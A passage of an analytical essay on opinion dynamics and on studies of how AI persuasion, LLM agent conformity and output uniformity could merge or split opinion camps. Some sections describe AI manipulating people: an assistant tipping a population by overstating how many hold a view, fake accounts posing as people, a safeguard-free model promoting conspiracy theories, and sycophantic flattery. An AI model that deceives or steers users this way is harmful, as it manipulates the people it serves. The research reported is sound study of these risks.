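Suppose first that there is no push. With c = 0.5, people who see a 60–40 majority choose its option 55 percent of the time, so the majority fades. With c = 2, they choose it 69 percent of the time. The majority then grows to 82 percent, then 93, and the population settles at about 98 to 2. If the 60–40 majority had favored the other option, the population would have settled at about 2 to 98. Two such stable states exist whenever c is above 1. Averaging never exaggerates a majority like this, because people who average move no further than the middle of what they hear.

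If a population with c = 2 has settled on the second option and an AI pushes it towards the first, support for the first option rises from 2 percent to 3.5 percent at h = 0.1, 6 percent at h = 0.2 and 12 percent at h = 0.26. At h = 0.27 it jumps to 99 percent, because the lower resting point has disappeared and only the higher one remains.

It disappears where the S-shaped curve only just touches the line on which choices equal the balance. At that point the curve has a slope of 1, so c(1 − q²) = 1 and q = −√(1 − 1/c). Putting this into the equation gives the threshold

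h* = √(1 − 1/c) − artanh(√(1 − 1/c))/c

for c above 1, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At c = 2 the threshold is 0.27. It is only 0.05 at c = 1.2 and rises to 0.43 at c = 3, so stronger conformity protects an established opinion for longer.

An assistant could push people toward a view without arguing for it, by overstating how many others hold it. In the equation, people respond to q + h, so a push of 0.27 has the same effect as overstating the first option's support by a little over 13 percentage points. An assistant that told everybody that 28 percent of people held a view when 15 percent did could tip this population.

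So far this is only bistability. A merger of camps needs at least two groups that hold different opinions at the same time.

### Nine language models and a hundred choices

The equation describes some populations of AI agents well. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, worked mostly with groups of 50 agents, all running on the same language model. At each step, their program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and the option each supported, and asked it to choose an option. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and was not shown its own last choice.

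The study covered nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Gemini and GPT families and 100 pairs of options. Most pairs were political, such as "pro-EU" against "euroskeptic", but six were harmless, such as cats against dogs. For each model and pair, the researchers measured how often an agent chose the first option at different balances of opinion and fitted c and h. The same S-shaped curve described almost all combinations of model and pair.

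When agents running Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on self-identification. When 70 percent started on biological sex classification, only some runs ended there. When 90 percent did, nearly every run ended there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the agents settled on renewable energy from every starting point. Agents running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B also always returned to self-identification on the gender question, so whether a second stable state exists depends on the model as well as the topic.

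The fitted values put more than 60 percent of the pairs below the threshold for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. For those pairs, the theory predicts that a group can get stuck on the option its members are biased against. To test this, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and ran each pair ten times, starting with 95 percent of the agents on that option. The threshold separated the pairs where the group stayed on that option from the pairs where it went back.

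These shares are rough because changing the wording of the instructions moved some pairs across the threshold, though all five wordings produced the S-shaped curve. In groups of up to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or rose slightly, while bias tended to fall. Larger models tended to follow the majority more than smaller ones in the same family, though the effect was pronounced in only one of three families. The biases of different models were mostly positively correlated, so mixing models might not cancel them out.

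### Effects that outlast their cause

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their choice. When 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification" joined 50 ordinary ones, the ordinary agents switched to that option, and they kept it after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, the group went back to its old opinion as soon as the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

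The lasting effect is an example of hysteresis, in which a population stays in its new state after the push that moved it has ended. The agents have no memory, but each one reads a list of the others' current choices, which pass on the effect of the earlier push. The researchers slowly replaced 30 stubborn agents on one side with 30 on the other, then reversed the process. The group switched opinion at a different point in each direction. With the same number of stubborn agents present, it could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before.

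The equation also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes. If there are z of them for every ordinary agent, all supporting the first option, and Q is the balance of opinion including them, then

Q = tanh[c(Q + h)] + z(1 − Q)

The tipping point is the value of z at which the lower resting point disappears. With c = 2 and no bias, it is about 19 stubborn agents per hundred ordinary ones. If the ordinary agents already lean slightly towards the first option (h = 0.1), 11 per hundred are enough. The tipping points that De Marzo and colleagues observed were close to the predicted ones on average, and for some pairs fewer than 10 percent were enough.

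These results come from language models, not people. The agents had no memory, saw everyone's opinion, gave each the same importance and had to pick one of two phrases. Someone who has opposed European unification for twenty years remembers having done so and hears mostly from friends, colleagues and relatives, many of whom agree. Memory alone would probably make a person much harder to tip than one of these agents. The experiment is directly relevant to settings where AI agents make decisions among themselves, and it shows that the equation can describe something other than a magnet.

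### Two communities under one push

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Two communities each follow the equation with c = 2. People give a weight of 1 to the balance in their own community and 0.1 to the balance in the other:

q₁ = tanh[2(q₁ + 0.1q₂ + h)]

q₂ = tanh[2(q₂ + 0.1q₁ + h)]

Without a push, the communities can hold opposite opinions for ever, each with about 97 percent of its members on its own side. Suppose an AI that both communities use begins to favour the first option. As h rises to just under 0.17, support for that option grows from 3 to about 15 percent in the second community and from 50 to 57 percent in the whole population. A survey at this point would show a modest shift, with the two communities still clearly divided. When h passes about 0.17, the second community switches to the first option, and support in the whole population exceeds 99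 percent. This is collapse for most practical purposes, though a few dissenters remain.

The second community tips at a push of 0.17, instead of the 0.27 it would take alone, because the first community adds to the push. If people gave the other community a weight of 0.2, a push of about 0.08 would be enough. Contact between camps narrows the gap gradually in the averaging models, but here it lowers the threshold for a sudden loss.

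When the AI stops favouring either option, the second community does not go back, because its members now see a majority for the first option in both communities. Restoring the old camp takes an opposite push of about 0.36 on that community alone, more than twice the push that removed it. A developer who reversed the bias for all users would not restore the split. Both communities would stay where they are until the opposite push reached about 0.34, and then both would switch to the second option.

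The result depends on conformity being this strong. With c = 1.2, the two communities could not stay on opposite sides even without an AI. In this model, conformity keeps the camps distinct and also makes their loss sudden and hard to reverse. Camps that exist for another reason, such as stubbornness about innate opinions, may not behave this way.

### Language-model agents in networks

Separate groups also preserve disagreement in some experiments with language models. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) placed 100 agents in networks that differed in homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to link to each other. The networks ranged from those where agents had contact only with the opposing side to those where they had contact only with their own. The agents debated in pairs whether the ship of Theseus, all of whose parts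 have been replaced, is still the same ship. After a debate, an agent could move one step towards its opponent on a seven-point opinion scale, move one step away, or stay put.

When Llama 3.2 3B agents started in two equal camps with plenty of contact between them, most moved to mild or moderate agreement within about 20 rounds. When they talked only to their own side, the camps dissolved much more slowly, and several opinions still coexisted after 100 rounds. Gemma 3 4B agents stayed split 50–50 throughout, no matter who they talked to.

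That changed when the agents could see how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. Gemma's agents now changed their opinions too, mostly towards agreement when contact between the camps was common, and hardly at all when the camps were separate. With Llama, an initial minority of 10 percent who agreed with the statement grew until agreement was the dominant opinion in every network except the fully separated one. This may reflect the model's existing tendency to agree rather than a committed minority tipping the population, because the minority always had the "agree" side and language models tend to accept positive statements.

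Probine, Bayiz and colleagues provide better evidence for such an inclination in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026). They simulated networks of 30 agents that posted messages about climate change, vaccines and gun control, and compared how well different models of opinion dynamics predicted the outcome. Giving the models a single position towards which all the agents drift cut the error in the predicted average by up to 88 percent. Adding stubbornness, or extra attention to like-minded neighbours, made little difference.

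The weight of an agent's initial opinion was never above 0.04, even though the instructions repeatedly restated the stance the agent was supposed to hold. Given the fitted weights, the gap between two opposed camps would eventually shrink to 12 percent or less of its original size, even if each camp listened only to itself. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, attachment to initial opinions keeps human camps apart, and these agents have almost none. Simulations that use them in place of people are therefore likely to overstate how easily camps merge.

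Not all groups of LLM agents tip suddenly. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss an imaginary man called Noah for 20 rounds, starting from views between strongly positive and strongly negative. DeGroot averaging predicted the opinions of DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly and fitted those of Mistral Large agents worst. The results may differ from those of De Marzo and colleagues because of the format. Agents who disliked Noah could move partway by writing that he had some good qualities, which is impossible for agents that must name one of two options.

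The same probably holds for people, whose opinions on European unification, for example, can shift gradually until they have to choose in a referendum. If so, AI could change what people think gradually but change what they publicly support suddenly.

### Committed minorities among people

The closest human counterpart to the stubborn agents is in an experiment on social conventions that Damon Centola and colleagues published in *Science* in 2018. People in ten online groups of 20 to 30 met in changing pairs and tried to agree on a name for a face in a photograph, earning money when their answers matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to use the same alternative every time. They changed the convention when they made up about a quarter of the group or more, but failed when they were fewer.

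That is a real tipping point in human behaviour, and it is fairly close to the one the equation gives for moderate conformity. But the participants presumably did not care what the face was called. Their only stake was in matching their partner, so holding out for the old name after most others had switched would have cost them money. On a contested political question, people have their own reasons for their position, and many would give up a good deal to keep it.

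In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and colleagues, two confederates joined four ordinary participants in each group and called blue slides green. About 8 percent of the participants' answers were "green" when the confederates said it every time, compared with about 1 percent when they were inconsistent. The confederates made up a third of each group, a larger share than Centola's needed, but they came nowhere near reversing the majority's view. The participants could see the slides for themselves and earned nothing by agreeing. Still, the drop from 8 to 1 percent suggests that consistency matters, and an AI can be far more consistent than any group of people.

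People can also get stuck in a state that most of them would rather leave. In 2021, James Andreoni and colleagues reported a laboratory experiment in which group members' preferences gradually turned against an established norm, but anyone who departed from it early incurred a penalty. Many groups kept the norm after it had become harmful. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon it. Measures that gave members a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups abandon the norm.

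So abrupt and lasting changes do occur in human groups, at least where people gain by acting alike. These experiments do not show how strongly people conform when they form a private view on immigration or European unification. An AI would also have an unusual route to such a tipping point. One assistant, however popular, does not look like a quarter of the population, but thousands of accounts that pose as people could, and so could a small group whose posts an algorithm shows more often. De Marzo and colleagues note that their agents respond to the opinions they observe, whatever the population's true composition.

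### When a stronger signal wins fewer people

In some models, by contrast, a stronger common influence preserves disagreement. Under bounded confidence, a signal can reach people with distant opinions only through others in between. Hegselmann's *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (2014) reports simulations with 50 ordinary agents and between 1 and 50 radicals who always hold the opinion 0.9. For some levels of tolerance, no ordinary agents joined the radicals when there were only a few, and all of them joined when there were somewhat more. With still more radicals, some ordinary agents stayed away again.

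A small example shows why. Ten people hold an opinion of 0.5, ten hold 0.7, and everyone listens only to opinions within 0.21 of their own. A fixed signal at 0.9 therefore reaches the upper ten but not the lower ten. If the signal counts as much as one person, the two groups pull each other together at about 0.61, too far from the signal to be influenced by it. If it counts as much as ten people, it moves the upper group slowly enough for the lower group to follow, and all twenty end at 0.9. If it counts as much as fifty, the upper group moves to 0.81 in the first round, while the lower group moves only to 0.6 and stays there permanently because the upper group is now out of its range.

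The simulations used a single, evenly spaced starting distribution and one run for each setting, and Hegselmann warns that random variation might change the results. In *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders*, Hegselmann and Krause (2015) then generalized the model to any constant signal and again found that a more intense signal may have less effect. An AI with a fixed answer is such a signal. The outcome is even harder to predict with two competing signals. In *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, Glass and Glass (2020) found many cases in which a stubborn group of medium size and moderate position did best. They also found that small changes in the settings could move all the ordinary agents from one group to its rival.

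Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of culture has a similarly surprising result, because a population of people who copy their neighbours can end up divided into regions that can no longer influence each other. Each person has several cultural features, such as language or religion, and each feature has one of several values, called traits. Neighbours interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree, and one then copies a trait from the other. The regions can no longer influence each other once their members have nothing in common, since such people never interact.

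*Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics* (González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2007) added a mass medium to this model as an extra neighbour for each of 2,500 people. The medium broadcast the most common trait for each feature, much as a language model might repeat the most common opinion in its training data. With five features and ten possible traits for each, the population became uniform without the medium or when people turned to it very rarely. When they turned to it 15 or 60 percent of the time, the population broke up into many cultures. With 30 possible traits, the population was already fragmented without the medium, and turning to it rarely reduced the number of cultures.

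The message fails because it cannot reach people who share nothing with it. If its traits are random and each of the five features has ten possible values, 59 percent of the population shares nothing with it at the start (0.9⁵). If people heard only the message, 41 percent would adopt it completely and 59 percent would never change. Neighbours can pass single traits to the others, giving them something in common with the message. Peres and Fontanari (2011) give a similar explanation of the puzzle in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*. Local contact makes the population uniform, and a strong medium replaces that contact.

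How weak a message can be and still unite people is disputed. In an earlier paper, *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (2009), the same two physicists argued that in a very large population even an extremely weak message breaks up uniformity. The number of cultures can also overstate diversity, because it counts a region of a single person as a culture. A population with one dominant culture and hundreds of isolated eccentrics therefore scores as highly diverse, though it might have only one camp if camps had to meet a minimum size.

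The assumption that matters most for AI is that the message cannot influence people who share nothing with it. Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez (2008), in *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field*, gave the message something in common with everyone. Once people's confidence in the message passed a threshold, it produced a single culture across the whole population, but below that threshold it tended to push people away from its position. In the model in *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift*, the message could also influence people who shared none of its traits, and in one regime it made the population more uniform.

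A television channel broadcasts the same programme to everybody and loses viewers who find it alien. An AI assistant can start from what each user already believes, use the user's language and examples from the user's life, and still lead different users to the same conclusion. González-Avella and colleagues tested a crude form of adaptation, a local medium that repeated the most common traits among each person's neighbours. When the message was weak, even this united people more effectively than a global medium. The backfire effect may protect a population from an AI that makes the same argument in the same words to everybody, but it would protect it much less from one that adapts its argument to each listener.

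## How far AI moves individual opinions, and in which direction

In recent experiments, people who disagreed with an AI at the start of a conversation moved towards its position, and they usually moved further than those who already agreed in part. They mostly did not show bounded confidence, the tendency to ignore opinions far from one's own, which would protect a distant camp from an AI with one fixed answer.

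These experiments show that AI can shift opinions. Whether opinions would collapse into one also depends on whether the AI moves both camps toward the same position, whether the shift lasts, and whether it persists after people hear an argument from the other side.

### What one conversation does

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which stance to argue for in each conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which took nine minutes on average. Agreement was 9.4 percentage points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and 15.2 points higher among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers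 estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise these figures to 15.9 and 26.5.

Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction. Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An AI may therefore not need to tailor its arguments to persuade people who disagree with it. But an assistant with years of someone's conversations to draw on could perhaps tailor its arguments much better than these systems did.

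The two studies differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction, but in the British experiment a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The British experiment is the better guide here because its sample is very large. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that messages people only read can still shift attitudes on divisive subjects, in this case an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

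Opinions about candidates are harder to move, at least in the United States. Hause Lin and colleagues had AI chatbots talk with voters before three elections, in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. The study included more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). On a 100-point scale, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. An AI arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, or 2.3 points according to a researcher quoted by Science in Poland. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

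Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* points out that in each country, people moved towards the candidate they liked less. The researchers therefore determined the direction by choosing which candidate the AI supported. If every voter talks to an AI that supports the other side, the camps move closer. If every voter talks to the pro-Harris AI, the average shifts towards Harris, and the gap narrows a little because Trump voters have further to move. Neither experiment shows which position an AI would defend if nobody assigned it one, although the biases Tsirtsis and colleagues found in edited posts suggest that different models would often lean the same way.

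### AI against human persuaders

One premise of the argument for collapse is that people give an AI more weight than they give one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this so far, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of its four experiments, humans and AI systems argued for one of ten stances on British policy, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

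| Persuader | Shift compared with control (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

A conversation with the AI therefore had nearly three times the effect of a conversation with an ordinary stranger. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so deference to a machine does not explain the difference. The AI had more effect because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable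 claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well.

So the premise holds for conversations with strangers, though trust has little to do with it. It may not hold for friends or relatives, whom the experiments did not include. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 participants, supports the point about trust. Labelling the partner as an AI made practically no difference to persuasion, but telling participants that it was trying to persuade them reduced the effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale.

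Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. If an AI brought two camps to agree in this way, their agreement would not be evidence that anyone had learned the truth.

AI can change people's actions as well as their opinions. In the fourth experiment, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per pound offered, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions such as signing petitions. Two groups' survey answers could therefore become more similar while the groups continue to sign different petitions.

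### From percentage points to a weight

In the example of the two camps on European unification, everybody moves a fraction a of the way towards a point v, and with modest random variation the peaks merge once a exceeds about 0.78. Estimating a from an experiment requires knowing where people started. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report this. In the first of their four experiments, 1,092 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had lost its safeguards. Their average belief was 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. If the AI was pulling people towards 100 in one case and 0 in the other, then

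a = 13.6 / (100 − 55) ≈ 0.30

a = 12.1 / 55 ≈ 0.22

Both are far below 0.78. The British results are similar. If the average participant started near 50 and the average opponent near 25, a weight of about 0.2 would explain both the 9.4-point shift overall and the 15.2-point shift among opponents. With that weight and v = 1, the two camps would move from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.40 and 0.80 and remain clearly separate. The estimated maximum shift of 26.5 points among opponents corresponds to a weight of about 0.35.

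This conversion assumes that the AI pulls people towards the end of the scale it was arguing for. An AI that recommended a compromise, which these experiments did not test, might do more to merge the camps. If it moved people from 25 to 40 while arguing for 50, its weight would be 0.6, and a shift of 25 points would bring both camps to the middle at once. But a compromise might also move people less, since it calls for a smaller change.

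An average shift also doesn't show how many people moved. Suppose the camp at 0.25 shifts by 15 points on average. Every member may have moved by 15 points, or 30 percent may have crossed to the other camp while the rest stayed put. In the second case, the split goes from 50–50 to 35–65, but those who remain are no closer to the other camp. Real shifts seem to be a mix of the two. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points, although the average was 12. In the contest with human persuaders, 48 percent of those who initially opposed the AI's stance ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

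### What is left months later

Early work on conspiracy theories suggested that the effects of AI persuasion would last, but changes in political opinions have been less durable. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent, with no sign of fading after two months. The newer experiment with GPT-4o reproduced the immediate effect, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about current events.

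| Persuader and subject | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AI, belief in conspiracy theories | 2 months | nearly all |
| AI, British political issues (2025) | 1 month | 36 to 42 percent |
| AI, candidates in the US election | 1 month | about a third |
| AI, ten British policy stances (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14 percent |
| Humans, the same ten stances | 5 to 10 months | not detectable |
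| AI, donations to charity | about 4.5 months | not detectable |

In the longest of these follow-ups, conducted in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Some of the difference between conspiracy theories and policies may come from what happens after the conversation. Someone who has given up a false belief about the moon landing may rarely meet anybody who argues for it, while someone who has softened on immigration still hears from the same family, party and newspaper. This is a guess, but it fits the Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

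### One conversation and years of use

A single conversation whose effect mostly wears off after a few months would pose little threat to anyone's opinions. But people who use an assistant have many conversations with it, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe the effect of repetition as an open question.

A rough calculation shows what repetition could do. Let r be the share of the shift that survives until the next conversation. If each conversation moves the person a fraction a of the remaining distance towards the AI's position, then right after each conversation the total shift settles at

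a / (1 − (1 − a)r)

of the way there. With a = 0.2 and one conversation a month, of which 40 percent survives, the total is 0.29, not much more than after the first. To reach 0.78, r would have to be about 0.93. If opinions fade at a steady rate, that means a full debate on the same question every two or three days, with the AI just as convincing every time.

Almost nobody lives like that, but a weaker influence that comes more often can have a larger effect. If an assistant moves someone by only 2 percent of the remaining distance every day, perhaps through its news summaries, and opinions fade at the same rate as before, the total settles at about 0.40. The 2 percent figure is invented, and an effect that small would be very hard to detect in a single-session experiment.

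An AI can influence people's opinions without debating them. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant's suggestions affected both what those people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. However, the researchers chose which answer the assistant favoured, and because the survey came right after the task, it provides little evidence about whether the effect lasted.

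A single conversation in an experiment can also overstate the effect of years of use. Researchers in these studies paid participants for their time and instructed the models to persuade them about a single issue. Most requests to an assistant have nothing to do with politics, and arguments lose their novelty when people hear them again. But experiments on isolated individuals leave out the amplification that can occur when their friends, teachers and journalists use the same assistant. An experimental estimate of a could therefore be too high for a person who seldom discusses politics with an AI, and too low for a whole population that regularly does.

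### Who listens and who digs in

Researchers arranged the conversations with AI in these experiments, but elsewhere a persuader first has to get people to talk to a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. According to the paper, traditional methods were still much easier to scale up, but the risk would grow as more people used chatbots. People already consult general-purpose assistants every day, so an assistant that leans toward one view matters more for the collapse of opinions than a campaign's chatbot.

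Among people who talk to an AI, attitudes to AI predict how far their opinions move better than politics does. Across all four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move. Political identification had no reliable association with how far people moved. The comparison can't show that using AI makes people more resistant, because people who are hard to persuade may just use AI more.

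*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* had ChatGPT argue for the consensus view among economists with people who disagreed, and found it less persuasive when they perceived it as biased. If only one political camp regards an assistant as hostile, that camp will resist it while the other may not. The gap between them could then narrow because only the trusting camp moves, or stay the same if that camp already agrees with the assistant. People may also dislike being the target of persuasion at all. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them, and found penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade.

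Backlash, in which an argument pushes people further from the position it supports, would protect camps even better than indifference, but the evidence for it is thin. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that moderates were easier to convince and that people with more extreme views could become entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. Those findings come from reading the conversations, and the study presents them as exploratory. In the much larger British experiments, opponents moved towards the AI's stance on average. They may still have included a small entrenched group, which would be enough to keep a minority camp in existence.

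### When another AI argues back

An AI's effect on someone's opinion can be reversed. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, then had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory dropped by 19.2 points after the correction and ended almost 6 points below where it had started. The correction had advantages that an ordinary opponent lacks, since it came immediately and exposed a deception.

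However, a person who hears both sides would not necessarily stay in the same camp. Suppose everybody alternates between an AI that moves them 0.30 of the way to one end of the scale and another that moves them 0.22 of the way to the other end. Each pair of conversations multiplies the difference between any two people's opinions by 0.7 × 0.78, or about 0.55. The first pair narrows the gap between the camps from 0.50 to 0.27, even though the two AIs disagree entirely.

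Studies in which an AI argues against people's views fit this pattern. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their view against an AI softened it moderately more than people who wrote an essay without one. They also came to think better of their opponents, but their views on three other issues did not change. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small study of 83 people, 59 percent changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 percent for a balanced chatbot and 33 percent for one that agreed.

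Other studies have AIs debate in front of a human judge, usually on questions where one side is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), some judges heard two copies of GPT-4o argue for and against a factual claim over three rounds, while others heard a single AI adviser argue for an assigned side. Debate helped people assess the claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about human judges. If opposing camps came to agree because of such debates, they would have learned something, at least on questions of fact.

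Developers partly determine whether both sides of a question get an AI advocate. When Costello and colleagues asked four recent models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88 to 97 percent of conversations. GPT-5.2 complied in 21 percent and mostly argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. Refusing to invent evidence for a conspiracy theory is a good policy, but if every major developer made its models refuse to argue for one side of a political question, all AI persuasion on that question would favor the other side.

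On factual questions, AI may also change what people tell others more in one direction than the other. In the same experiment, conversations against a conspiracy theory reduced the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised that share by no more than 9 points with any model, although three of the four models had changed private beliefs about as much in both directions. Participants wrote only mock posts, so the effect on a real network is uncertain.

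### Assistants that agree with everyone

Most of these experiments gave the AI a position to defend. Ordinary assistants often tell users they are right instead, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophancy makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases their confidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering responses made people surer that they had been right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

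When opinion is split into two camps, an AI's flattery can counteract its pull towards a common position. Suppose the camps are at 0.25 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an assistant that agrees with everybody moves each person 0.2 of the way towards the nearer end. The camps move to 0.20 and 0.80, and the gap between them grows from 0.50 to 0.60. If the assistant also pulls everybody towards 0.5 equally strongly, the lower camp settles halfway between 0 and 0.5 and the upper camp halfway between 0.5 and 1, which is where they began. In this case, an AI could influence everybody a great deal without changing the distribution of opinions.

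That protection depends on flattery, which developers have good reasons to remove, since an assistant that confirms its users' mistakes is a bad assistant. Removing it without attending to the model's own lean could make people better informed while also bringing opposing camps closer together. Flattery also requires information about the user's opinion, which a request for three paragraphs on this week's vote in the European Parliament may not provide.

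## Evidence on the variety of opinions and of AI outputs

An assistant that never argues for anything could still make a population's opinions more uniform if millions of people read the same answer and pass it on. This argument combines three claims: AI outputs are less varied than human opinions, people who use AI express themselves more alike, and populations end up with fewer distinct opinions. There is fairly strong evidence for the first claim, suggestive evidence for the second, and hardly any for the third, which is the only one that amounts to collapse.

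### How similar the models' answers are

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real users and reports on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

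These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would be if both answered the same request. Randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they mostly concern unrelated subjects, and Jiang and colleagues offer them only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead examines pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains after allowing for that.

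The two groups also describe the answers differently. In a two-dimensional chart, the metaphors for time form two prominent regions, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. Ninety percent mentioned a river, only 3 percent mentioned anything to do with weaving, and the rest made a variety of rarer comparisons. The answers therefore form one very large cluster and many tiny ones, though the chart made them look like two.

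People might be just as repetitive as language models, since the river is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that most of the answers they had paid people to write came from language models, so they did not use them.

### Compared with people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to opinions than metaphors are, and it includes the human comparison that the other studies lack. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four replies. Two replies expressed opposite ends of a scale of values, such as religious and secular. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default. The researchers put the same requests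 to 21 models and had another model place the replies on the same scales. In English, the models' scores were almost all on the side of secular values and self-expression, a region that contained only 41 percent of people's preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values.

I think this is the strongest evidence for the first claim, though it does not show that the models represent one camp out of several.

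Human preferences were widely spread around a single peak close to "balanced", while AI outputs were narrowly spread and off to one side. However, the survey could have missed separate camps, because each person's score is an average over about seven requests per scale, and averages drift towards the middle unless people take the same side every time.

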